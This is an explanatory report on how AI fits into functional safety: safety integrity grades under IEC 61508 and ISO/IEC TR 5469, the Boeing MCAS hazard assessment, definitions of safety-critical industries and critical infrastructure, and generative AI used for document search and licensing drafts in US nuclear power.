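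Car makers rate each hazardous situation by how severe the injuries could be, the share of driving time in which it could arise, and how well drivers and others could avoid harm. For example, a lane-keeping system might steer suddenly towards oncoming traffic. The injuries could be fatal and drivers meet oncoming traffic constantly, so severity and exposure both get the top rating. If fewer than 90 percent of drivers could normally recover, the function is ASIL D, the highest grade. It is ASIL C if at least 90 but fewer than 99 percent could, and ASIL B if at least 99 percent could. QM, the grade below ASIL A, means ordinary quality management is enough.

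Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, treat the three scales as equivalent. This is fine for a rough orientation, but an engineer can't convert one grade into another. Level E has no requirements while SIL 1 has a fair number, and a car function can get a lower grade because drivers are good at recovering from its failures. The US military's MIL-STD-882E uses another scheme, grading software partly by how much control it has. A supplier who offers an AI component "for SIL 2 use" has therefore shown little about whether it suits a car or an aircraft.

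### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

Many engineers believe that IEC 61508 rules out AI in all but the least demanding safety functions. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, wrote that the standard advises against AI from SIL 2 upward and in practice forbids it in many critical infrastructures. Lundteigen tells her students that the current edition, from 2010, doesn't permit AI. The Analog Devices blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, written by an engineer, more carefully states that AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and that the standard is neutral at SIL 1.

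The advice comes from one row, whose full name is "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", in a table of techniques for designing software architecture. In the 1997 draft, the technique is neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. The 2010 edition kept the row's name, and the blog post reports the same grades for it.

The neighbouring rows include ways for a running program to cope with faults, such as error-correcting codes, retrying a failed operation, and falling back to reduced service. In that context, the row covers using AI to correct faults, not a learned model that spots a person beside a robot. A team may still use a "not recommended" technique if it records its reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

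The narrow reading fits the text better, but developers still have to satisfy the rest of the standard, which is written for software with an explicit specification and code that people can review. A trained network has neither. Lundteigen adds that an AI system's performance may degrade over time. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) writes that the usual checks mostly work for software that reasons with written rules, but that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle a trained network whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Neural networks are therefore nearly banned at SIL 3, for reasons that have little to do with the famous row. The IET concludes that developers will have to use alternative safety arguments where the standard's methods don't work.

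A good service record is one possible alternative. IEC 61508 lets developers reuse existing software that has proved reliable in use, but The 61508 Association expects auditable records of how many copies are running, a full fault history, and past conditions of use similar to those planned. Developers who want to pool hours from several versions must justify doing so with numbers. A popular language model quickly accumulates a very large number of hours in use, but hours spent drafting emails provide no evidence of how it would perform when shutting down a reactor.

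Other industries' standards differ. The railway software standard EN 50716 has a separate table row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so the argument about fault correction doesn't arise there. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the responsible working group plans an amendment explaining that the table is mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. The Analog Devices engineer found no mention of AI in ISO 26262, even though car makers were already using a lot of AI.

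The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies, but the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition. Voting on a draft of the software part closed in May 2025 (IEC, 2025). Voting on Part 7, the overview of techniques, closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC (2026) still lists that part as in development.

The new edition will sort AI into "software technology classes". In one draft of the scope, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the standard applies to class I, and to class II together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The corresponding sentence in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a draft of the software part, also mentions class III, but the wording is too confusing to tell whether the standard would apply to it.

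Safety engineers faced a similar problem with programmable controllers. Lundteigen recounts that until the 1980s they built shutdown logic from electromechanical relays. Many distrusted the controllers because software was harder to understand and verify, and its faults could stay hidden for years. The industry eventually agreed on conditions for using them, which the first edition of IEC 61508 set out in 1998. AI may well follow the same path, though engineers could at least read a controller's program line by line.

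### Sorting AI by class and use

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI both by how well engineers can assure the technology and by what they use it for.

Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover what the standards lack. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be class I, since engineers can review them like any other code, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

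The difference often depends on whether anyone can write a usable specification. "Detect all pedestrians" is hard to specify because someone has to think of every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. Some industrial standards for detecting people break the task into smaller requirements, such as the value and tolerance that a certain number of pixels must return. Engineers can check those requirements whether or not the detector uses AI.

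The second sorting has six usage levels. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the chemical vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model that decides when to cut off the catalyst |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A model that diagnoses a failing thermometer |
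| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | An assistant that writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision-making | An assistant that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often the vessel needs its shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function and fully separated from it | A sales forecast on another network |

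At level D, existing standards are enough for any class of AI, because the separation provides the protection. At all other levels, class I AI can follow existing standards, class II needs additional requirements, and class III has no accepted route. Only level D allows AI that keeps learning while in use. At the other levels, training has to end before the system goes into service, because a model that keeps changing is no longer the one the engineers tested.

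Level C also includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure wouldn't make the risk unacceptable. The learned detector of early warning signs belongs there as long as the risk is acceptable without it. Once the engineers have relied on it to lower the shutdown function to SIL 1, its failure could make the risk unacceptable, so it no longer belongs in level C.

The SIL still applies alongside the usage level. The required level of safety is the same with or without AI, so a shutdown function that needs SIL 2 still needs it when a neural network makes the decision. The report also sets no measured performance threshold between class II and class III, so two competent teams could disagree about whether their extra testing had made a network class II.

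The report describes AI as a model that holds knowledge plus an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin raises a different objection, that this doesn't fit adaptive control. NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the control commands so that a pilot could fly almost normally after losing some control surfaces. The output was a set of commands to the aircraft, with no conventional algorithm of the kind in the report's description between the network and the controls. The objection is fair for such systems, though prediction is only one of the report's examples of an output. The description fits many industrial uses well enough, such as recognising people or predicting faults.

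TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody can formally comply with it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the guidance part as covering both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Since the draft of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II, developers of most neural networks will need both documents.

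### NASA's checklist

Engineers can grade a function only after someone has noticed that it affects safety. NASA's 2004 software safety standard has a checklist for identifying safety-critical software, and matching any one item is enough. The first seven items apply only to software in a system that a hazard analysis has found to be safety-critical, while the last two apply to any software. The AI examples are illustrations.

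| The software... | An AI application that would match |
|---|---|
| causes a hazard or contributes to one | A planner that chooses a crewed rover's route |
| controls or mitigates a hazard | A model that keeps a robot arm away from astronauts |
| controls a safety-critical function | A learned engine controller |
| processes safety-critical commands or data | A model that filters cabin pressure readings |
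| detects a hazardous state, and reports or corrects it | A leak detector |
| limits the damage once a hazard has occurred | A model that directs fire suppression |
| runs on the same processor as safety-critical software | An image compressor on the flight computer |
| processes data or analyses trends that lead directly to safety decisions | A model that predicts from vibrations when a wind tunnel's fan will break |
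| verifies or validates a safety-critical system, fully or in part | An assistant that judges whether flight software has passed its tests |

The image compressor has no safety task, but it is on the list because it runs where it could take memory or processor time from software that has one. IEC 61508 applies the highest SIL to everything on a shared computer for the same reason.

The item on data and trends covers analysis tools, and the one on verification covers testing tools, even if those tools don't control anything. NASA's example of a safety decision is when to turn off the power to a wind tunnel before it destroys itself. If an engineer bases that decision on a model's forecast, the forecasting software is safety-critical even if it runs on an office computer. The word "directly" in the data item excludes software that only supplies background information. The verification item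 has no such limit, and the words "in part" make it very broad. An AI tool that reviews one batch of test results for a flight control system would qualify.

NASA's 2022 standard has a shorter list of five criteria, all close to items in the first group, and the project must trace them to a hazard analysis. The list no longer has separate items for data analysis and testing tools, so a project team has to ask whether the hazard analysis depends on them. The answer can decide whether AI work may start, because NASA advises projects to keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless they have an approved safety case. A team that wanted a language model to judge its test results would have needed one under the 2004 wording but might not under the 2022 wording, even though a wrong "pass" would be just as dangerous.

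### How Boeing classified MCAS

A function's grade is unreliable if the hazard assessment behind it is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, and it did what Boeing had specified.

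Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The function moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian accident investigators' final report (2019), this rating meant Boeing didn't have to do the detailed failure analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic failures. The investigators found that reliance on a single sensor had appeared acceptable because Boeing made incorrect assumptions about the crew's response and didn't fully review what the crew would see and hear. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic,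 the design should have failed certification, because the rules don't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure.

The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. In the terms of the vessel example, Boeing had credited the pilots as a protection layer. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would move it, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause this. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the single cause of several alarms, and their manuals did not describe MCAS.

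Boeing had evidence that the assumption was doubtful. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020). The committee found that Boeing had not shared this with the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

Boeing also expanded MCAS after the first assessment. The original version could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. The later version also worked at low speeds and could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees per activation. It could activate again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it, and did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the expansion, so they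 were relying on a rating for a weaker version of the function.

The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

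## What makes a whole industry safety-critical

Boeing's engineers rated one function of one aircraft, but lawmakers and researchers often call all of aviation, or all of healthcare, safety-critical. Papers have repeated a definition of a safety-critical industry since the 1990s, along with lists of examples that don't match.

### One definition, several lists

By one definition, an industry is safety-critical if safety is "of paramount importance" in it and failure or malfunction may kill or seriously injure people, seriously damage the environment, or harm plant or property. *Understanding project uncertainty in safety-critical industries* (Saunders, Gale and Sherry, 2013) uses this definition to introduce a study of British nuclear and aerospace projects, and credits it to Falla (1997) and to *Rethinking healthcare as a safety-critical industry* (Wears, 2012). *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction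 in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) repeats it word for word in a review of research on how people work with AI.

The wording closely resembles the definitions of a safety-critical system and doesn't quite fit an industry. A flight computer can malfunction, but it is hard to say what it would mean for aviation to malfunction. The sensible reading is that an industry is safety-critical if some of its systems could do serious harm when they fail.

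"Paramount" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that an industry does put safety first or that it ought to. It has to mean the second, because otherwise an industry could avoid the label by neglecting safety. The word matters a good deal because the rest of the definition is very broad. For example, "serious" applies to injuries and environmental damage but not to property damage, so a forklift truck that dents some shelving would satisfy the second half of the definition.

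*Responding to project uncertainty*, a later paper by Saunders, Gale and Sherry, cites Wears for a different wording. It defines a safety-critical project as one with hazards that people must control because those hazards can harm the environment, staff or the public. This definition leaves out harm to property and does not require anything to fail. Definitions of safety-critical projects and industries therefore differ over whether they depend on failure or hazard, as definitions of safety-critical systems do, and both wordings are attributed to Wears.

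| Source | Industries named as examples |
|---|---|
| Wears | Nuclear power, aviation, shipping, energy extraction and refining, military operations, finance |
| Saunders and colleagues | Nuclear power plants, offshore oil platforms, chemical plants, commercial aviation, rail |
| Bach and colleagues | Construction, healthcare, energy, aviation, space, transportation |

Wears calls the industries on his list "hazardous" rather than safety-critical. Finance differs from the others because a banking collapse can do enormous harm without physically injuring anyone, so banking is more like an essential service than a dangerous activity.

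The 2013 list consists of plants and vehicles whose worst accidents are easy to imagine. Bach and colleagues mostly name whole sectors, such as "energy", which could include a firm that fits solar panels to roofs, and "transportation", which could include a bicycle courier. They add construction and healthcare. In their later paper, Saunders and colleagues mention both as lower-hazard sectors where researchers still disagree about whether safety theories from nuclear plants and aircraft carriers apply.

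### Judging an industry by its dangers

The definition is a test of possible consequences. Every industry in the table meets it, except perhaps finance, and so do many others, since farms, swimming pools and breweries can all kill people. Even companies that develop powerful AI models might meet it. The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish a reactor from a building site. A reactor accident could force a whole region to evacuate, while most building accidents injure one or two people.

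The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a different test in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well people run them, because of two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack to intervene.

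The accident at the English chemical reactor shows both. Low oil in a gearbox has nothing to do with cooling, but the rule about freezing the controls connected the two. The reaction then kept producing heat whether or not anyone had noticed the connection.

Perrow's test separates industries that the consequence test treats alike. A dam failure can drown a town, but a dam's parts interact in simple and visible ways, so Perrow grouped dams separately from nuclear plants. However, his test takes little account of how severe an accident would be. Automated share trading meets his criteria because it is complex and very tightly coupled, yet it can lose fortunes in minutes without hurting anyone. The test predicts how hard accidents will be to prevent, so it is most useful for industries that already meet the consequence test.

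It also shows how AI could make an industry more dangerous even if the AI controls nothing. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI may bring unexpected kinds of failure into reactor systems and erode the skills of operators, regulators and researchers. An AI tool that several departments rely on connects them in a way the plant's designers never analysed. In Perrow's terms, that adds interactive complexity, even if the tool is accurate.

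### Judging an industry by its record or its habits

Some researchers look at how well an industry copes with danger. René Amalberti, a French physician and expert on human error, wrote about "ultra-safe" systems, which have very few accidents. Sujan (2018), in *Safety Management in High-Risk Industries*, gives civil aviation and nuclear power as examples. He attributes their success partly to the way they look for risks before anything goes wrong, explain why they believe they are safe so that others can challenge the reasoning, and keep learning from experience.

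A good safety record is a sensible goal for a safety-critical industry, but a poor test of whether an industry is safety-critical. Public libraries have very few fatal accidents, yet they don't need to be regulated like airlines. Under this test, an industry would also leave the category after a disaster, when it most needs attention. Saunders and colleagues include offshore oil in their 2013 list, although the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A new industry, such as drone delivery, has no long record to test.

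In the 1980s, researchers on high-reliability organisations studied the practices of American air traffic control, the Navy's aircraft carriers and one nuclear plant, all of which seemed safer than Perrow's theory predicted. According to the later paper by Saunders and colleagues, the researchers found that all three gave safety a high priority, let people close to a problem make decisions within a strong hierarchy, kept backup equipment and staff, and encouraged people to report mistakes. The organisations did make errors, but they worried constantly about what might fail and reacted quickly when something did.

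The two schools disagree about backups. High-reliability researchers think that spare equipment and staff give an organisation room to recover. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1993 that backups can add to the complexity that causes accidents. Backups can do both, so whether one makes a system safer probably depends on whether it is separate from what it protects. A second pump with its own power supply adds less complexity than one that shares a control computer with the first.

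Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, raised a more basic objection in 2014. Researchers can't test whether high-reliability organisations have the characteristics that supposedly define them unless they can identify those organisations in advance. If researchers choose organisations because they have those characteristics, finding the characteristics is not evidence for the theory. Organisations chosen for their good records may include some that were lucky, and the theory would also need a separate standard for how good a record has to be.

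One possible reply is to stop sorting organisations into two groups and look for high-reliability practices in any organisation. Saunders combined earlier descriptions into an "ideal type", a model of a perfect high-reliability organisation that no real one has to match. Saunders and colleagues interviewed 30 managers and specialists on nine British-led nuclear and aerospace projects. The interviewers asked them to describe times when they had faced uncertainty, without mentioning the theory, and the researchers compared the 47 accounts with the ideal type.

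They found many of the practices, more widely in nuclear projects than in aerospace, but these were often fragile and depended on a few key people. This answers part of Hopkins's objection, because anyone can now look for the practices without first deciding which organisations are reliable. The study doesn't show that the practices prevent accidents, because none of the nine projects was finished and the researchers did not try to link practices to results.

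Even if the practices work, a regulator can't use them to decide which industries need strict rules. A chemical company that hides its mistakes is not a high-reliability organisation, but it needs inspection more than a well-run competitor does.

| Test | Clearly included | Excluded or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Possible consequences | Nuclear power, aviation, chemicals, healthcare, construction | Finance, on the physical harms alone |
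| Complexity and coupling | Nuclear power, many chemical plants | Dams, most building sites |
| Very few accidents | Civil aviation, nuclear power | Healthcare, new industries |
| High-reliability practices | Particular organisations, such as the aircraft carriers studied | Badly run organisations in any industry |

Possible consequences are the best starting point for deciding which industries need special rules, because the other tests either ignore severity or reward past success. Perrow's two properties can then help decide how much analysis an industry needs. The other two tests are better for judging whether the rules are working.

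### Healthcare as the hard case

Wears pointed out in 2012 that healthcare had not been considered a safety-critical industry, although it made up about 15 percent of the US economy and many patients suffered or died in ways that might have been preventable. He argued that people in healthcare would have to see it as safety-critical to make it safer. He added that healthcare differs considerably from most engineered safety-critical systems, and that including it should change how people think about safety-critical industries in general.

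Part of the difference is in how the harm is spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 hospitals has one preventable death a month. The yearly total is

1,000 × 12 = 12,000 deaths,

as many as in 40 crashes of airliners carrying 300 people each. A reactor accident that killed 1,000 people once every 500 years would cause an average of two deaths a year. Yet the reactor accident would lead to a national inquiry, while most of the hospital deaths would be known only to the families and the ward.

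Standards for engineered systems mostly grade one event at a time. A drug error that kills one patient is less severe than a plane crash, so it gets a lower grade on a scale based on severity alone, even if drug errors kill many more people in total. A regulator who applied aviation's scale to hospitals could underrate the errors that cause most of the harm.

Frequent harm is easier to regulate in one respect because people can count it. A group of hospitals can introduce an AI tool in some wards before others and find out fairly soon whether fewer patients die. Meltdowns are too rare for a nuclear operator to learn much about them this way, so it has to rely on analysis and argument. The FDA's requirement that makers of sepsis tools keep measuring performance after the sale suits healthcare better than a similar rule would suit reactor shutdown systems.

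Healthcare also lacks many of the safety practices and institutions of the older safety-critical industries. Sujan found that hospitals still managed risk mostly by investigating harm that had already happened. England had about 20 regulatory bodies for health and social care, and none had overall responsibility for patient safety. Interest in safety cases was largely limited to medical devices and health software. An AI tool might therefore arrive at a hospital with a careful safety case from its maker but none for the ward that would use it.

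A practice copied from another industry may not produce the same result. England's National Health Service introduced incident reporting around 2003, modelled on commercial aviation. Staff have since filed huge numbers of reports, but Sujan describes studies in which they feared blame and got no feedback, and in which doctors regarded reporting as a job for nurses. Managers also used the number of reports to track how often incidents happened, although it is a poor measure of that. A hospital that relied on such reports to monitor a new AI tool could easily conclude that the tool was safe because nobody had reported a problem.

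The level of danger also varies within healthcare. Hignett and colleagues (2013) describe healthcare as a very complex industry that does clinical and non-clinical work in many settings. An intensive care unit has some of the tight coupling that worried Perrow, since a patient may die within minutes if a ventilator fails. A skin clinic usually has days or weeks to correct a mistake. Wears is right that healthcare is safety-critical, because it can clearly cause harm. But a hospital still has to find out which of its wards, machines and programs can cause that harm.

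### From the industry to the AI inside it

An industry is safety-critical because some of its systems can do serious harm, so an AI system isn't safety-critical just because a safety-critical industry uses it. For example, an airline might use one model to set ticket prices and another to check photographs of engine blades for cracks, but only the second could contribute to a crash.

An industry also doesn't become safety-critical just because it uses a safety-critical system. A hotel might install a camera system that alerts staff when a swimmer appears to be drowning. The system is safety-critical on any of the usual definitions, because a swimmer it misses may die. That doesn't make hotels a safety-critical industry, at least in the sense that nuclear power is one. The system's failure is just as dangerous even though hotels are missing from everyone's list of safety-critical industries.

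Applying safety rules too widely has different consequences from applying them too narrowly. A hospital that applies the full safety regime to its appointment software wastes money and engineers' time, and may give up on a useful product. If a hotel assumes that safety rules are for other industries, perhaps nobody will test its pool camera when the pool is crowded or the sun is low.

The inference can also make research harder to interpret. Bach and colleagues selected studies in which people used AI in a safety-critical industry. They found that the AI's most common role was helping people make decisions, but that could mean helping a radiologist find a tumour or helping a manager plan staff rotas. Lessons about trust or overreliance from one may not apply to the other. Readers of such reviews need to know both where people used the AI and what happened when it was wrong.

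The industry is still decent evidence of whether a tool is safety-critical. Far more of the software in a nuclear plant than in a hotel could contribute to a serious accident, and a buyer usually knows the industry before knowing exactly what a tool will do. A company or regulator can reasonably use the industry to decide which tools to examine, as long as it then traces what would happen if each tool failed. Nuclear power is a good place to try this because it meets every test based on danger, yet its first uses of generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) have been in paperwork.

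### Document search at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, supplies about 8 percent of the state's electricity, according to ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. It was the first US nuclear plant to install generative AI on site. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), has more than 9,000 procedures for running and maintaining the plant, and its staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching records before it adopted the tool.

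The tool, Neutron, comes from a local startup called Atomic Canyon. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) describes how the company downloaded about 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Atomic Canyon used them to train models that represent the meaning of a sentence as numbers, so that a search can find relevant passages even if their wording differs from the query. Neutron then writes a short summary of the results. It runs on computers at the plant, without a connection to the cloud, so that sensitive documents stay on site.

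By autumn 2025, all 1,300 workers had access to Neutron, according to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026). PG&E's chief risk officer, Maureen Zawalick, gave the example of a safety valve investigation. Twelve people would once have needed about 180 days to gather the documents before anyone could start to fix the valve. With Neutron, the same number of people could do it in 40 days. This is the company's own estimate for one case, but if it is roughly right, the tool could make the plant safer by getting a faulty valve repaired months earlier.

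The same example shows why calling the tool "only document search" doesn't settle how critical it is. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that a failed search isn't risky, because a worker can go back to the old way of looking. That is true if the search finds nothing. But if it finds nine of the ten documents that matter, the worker has no reason to look for the tenth, which might record that engineers changed the valve's design in 1994. The tool could also summarize a procedure incorrectly. The procedure itself wouldn't change, but that protects only workers who read it.

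Neutron is safety-critical under the industry argument because it is used in a nuclear plant. PG&E describes it as a "copilot" rather than a decision-maker, which suggests that it isn't. Neither description is specific enough, because the risk depends on the task. No plausible error leads to an accident when somebody uses Neutron to find an old training schedule. But if a team uses it to collect the history of a safety valve, an omission could lead to a bad repair, although tests and inspections would probably catch it. PG&E could require an independent search only for the second kind of task.

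The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed group that oversees the plant, learned of the project from the news. It looked into the project in late 2024 and early 2025 and had no safety concerns. In 2026 its consultant, Richard McWhorter, still saw no significant ones, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). But he advised the committee to review PG&E's plans frequently, because the technology could affect safety.

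That advice is sound, because the tool's role may grow. When the companies announced the project, executives told Utility Dive, a trade outlet, that Neutron might eventually play a more direct part in building and operating plants. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society told The Markup that she didn't trust PG&E to stop at a single narrow task. Few formal rules covered that next step. An October 2024 study for the NRC found fewer than 100 AI-related gaps in its regulations, but no practical AI standards from elsewhere that could help fill them. Atomic Canyon briefed the regulator voluntarily.

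### AI-drafted licence applications

A tool that drafts licensing documents is even further from the reactor's controls, yet it has attracted much stronger criticism. In the US, a company that wants to build or run a reactor has to give the NRC a detailed analysis of what could go wrong and how the plant would prevent or contain it. The NRC bases its decision to grant a licence partly on that analysis.

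In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test of Gordian, an AI tool from Everstar. Gordian converted a safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into the form that the NRC requires. It produced 208 pages in a day, work that normally takes a team four to six weeks, and listed missing information. An expert checked the result and found it rigorous.

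Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains that this was one chapter, produced as a proof of concept, although some coverage made it sound like a complete application. The department is also trying to speed up licensing, and its announcement doesn't give the number of errors the expert found or how long the checking took. The test shows that AI can do the conversion very quickly, but it is weak evidence about how often a mistake would reach the regulator.

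Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) had already argued against this kind of use in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their main argument is that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, not just to produce documents. In their view, those people gain much of that understanding by working out the analysis. A company that generated the text could submit a convincing application even if its engineers didn't know why their plant was safe.

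They also argue that a tiny mistake can spread from one part of the analysis to others and lead to a serious accident. Human reviewers may miss it because people tend to trust automated output, and a subtle omission is hard to spot in a fluent document. Proper checking might take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite NASA researchers who found no good evidence that language models can write sound arguments for safety cases, and warned that automation could change the human's job in ways that "set the human up to fail."

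Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model of the time answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and both models are now far behind the best. The paper contrasts such scores with the "95–99 percent" reliability that it says nuclear systems need. That range matches only SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and the shutdown system at Sizewell B had to work 99.99 percent of the time. The share of questions a model answers correctly is also not comparable to the share of emergencies in which a shutdown system works.

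The argument about understanding doesn't depend on accuracy, so it still applies to more accurate models. How much it matters depends on the task. In the Gordian test, people had already analysed the reactor, and the AI rearranged their work for a different regulator, so there was less understanding to lose. The Department of Energy also describes a tool from Microsoft and the department's Idaho National Laboratory that generates engineering and safety analysis reports. If engineers let such a tool decide which accidents to consider, Guerra and Khlaaf's objection applies in full.

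The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI throughout nuclear permitting. That would treat a tool that reformats tables like one that writes the accident analysis, which applies the industry-wide argument to a slightly narrower area. But a ban is easier to enforce than a distinction between tasks, and a regulator who can't see how an applicant used AI might prefer it for that reason.

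The department hasn't answered AI Now by name, but its announcement includes a principle that serves as an indirect reply: "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate." The NRC, which FedScoop lists among the department's collaborators on the Gordian test, doesn't seem to have responded to the criticism either. The principle would address the worry about errors if the experts reliably caught them. Planting mistakes in AI-written chapters and counting how many the reviewers miss would test this, but neither side has reported such a trial.

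The department may weaken its own reply with its next planned step, an AI agent that checks AI-written documents against the NRC's guidance before submission. As an extra check, the agent could find omissions that a tired reviewer would miss. If it replaces some of the human checking, the risk is the same as when one model writes both the code and the tests. Heidy Khlaaf, one of the two critics, told the news site 404 Media that slides about the department's plans went as far as "the elimination of human intervention", according to the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

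## Critical infrastructure and how it differs from hazardous industry

Critical infrastructure is a category governments use for assets and services whose loss would seriously harm society, whether or not they are dangerous in themselves. It includes banks and telephone networks. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California is both critical and hazardous, because the state relies on its electricity and its reactors could release radioactive material. Safety engineers deal mostly with the risk of a release.

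### Harm from operating and harm from stopping

A hazardous industry harms people through what it does or releases, such as an explosion or a toxic cloud, while critical infrastructure harms them when it stops working. An activity can fit both descriptions, one or neither.

| | Stopping would seriously harm society | Society could manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| An accident could kill people | Nuclear power | A fireworks factory |
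| An accident is unlikely to kill anyone | Card payments | An office-supplies shop |

Hazardous industries are defined by the harm their accidents can cause, whereas critical infrastructure is defined by the harm that follows when a service stops. When a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede in 2000, it killed 23 people but caused no shortage of essential goods or services elsewhere. A week without card payments would involve no explosion, but it would leave many people unable to buy food or fuel.

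The second test depends on how long the stoppage lasts and whether anything else can take over. Suppose a city has four water treatment works, each able to supply 35 percent of the water the city needs. If one stops, the other three can still supply 105 percent, so no single works is critical. If two stop, supply falls to 70 percent. If all four use the same AI controller, one bad update could stop them together, which would make the controller critical. Hazards don't depend on substitutes, since a second fireworks factory across town doesn't make the first less dangerous.

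### The American, European and British definitions

| | What counts | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety | Chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, defence industry, emergency services, energy, finance, food and agriculture, government, healthcare, information technology, nuclear, transport, water |
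| European Union | Assets, networks and systems necessary for a service that is crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment | Energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, food |
| United Kingdom | Infrastructure whose loss or compromise could badly disrupt essential services, or significantly affect national security, defence or the working of the state | Chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport, water; data centres since September 2024 |

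Congress wrote the American definition in 2001, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) confirms that it is still law. The 16 sectors come from presidential directives, so a president can change them without Congress. A 2024 memorandum kept the list as it was, although the Department of Homeland Security had raised the possibility of adding space and the bioeconomy. There were still 16 sectors in August 2026, according to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, contains no new list or definition.

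The EU's definition comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, under which national authorities name individual organisations within the 11 sectors. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service, has its infrastructure in the country, and could suffer an incident that would significantly disrupt the service. The authorities weigh how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, and what alternatives exist. They had until 17 July 2026 to name these organisations. Most of those named must then assess their risks, take measures against them, and report serious incidents within 24 hours. Banks and digital companies are exempt from most of these duties because other EU laws cover them.

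In 2024 the UK designated data centres as critical infrastructure, the first addition to the list since 2015. The government promised operators support in an emergency, but the designation did not by itself impose duties on them. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to put larger data centres under cybersecurity rules.

None of the three lists follows the stopping test strictly. The British government protects some nuclear and chemical sites because of the danger they pose to the public, even if nobody depends on their output. The US programme that ranks individual assets has judged them by deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation, and effects on national security. A chemical leak could score highly on deaths and evacuation without interrupting any essential service.

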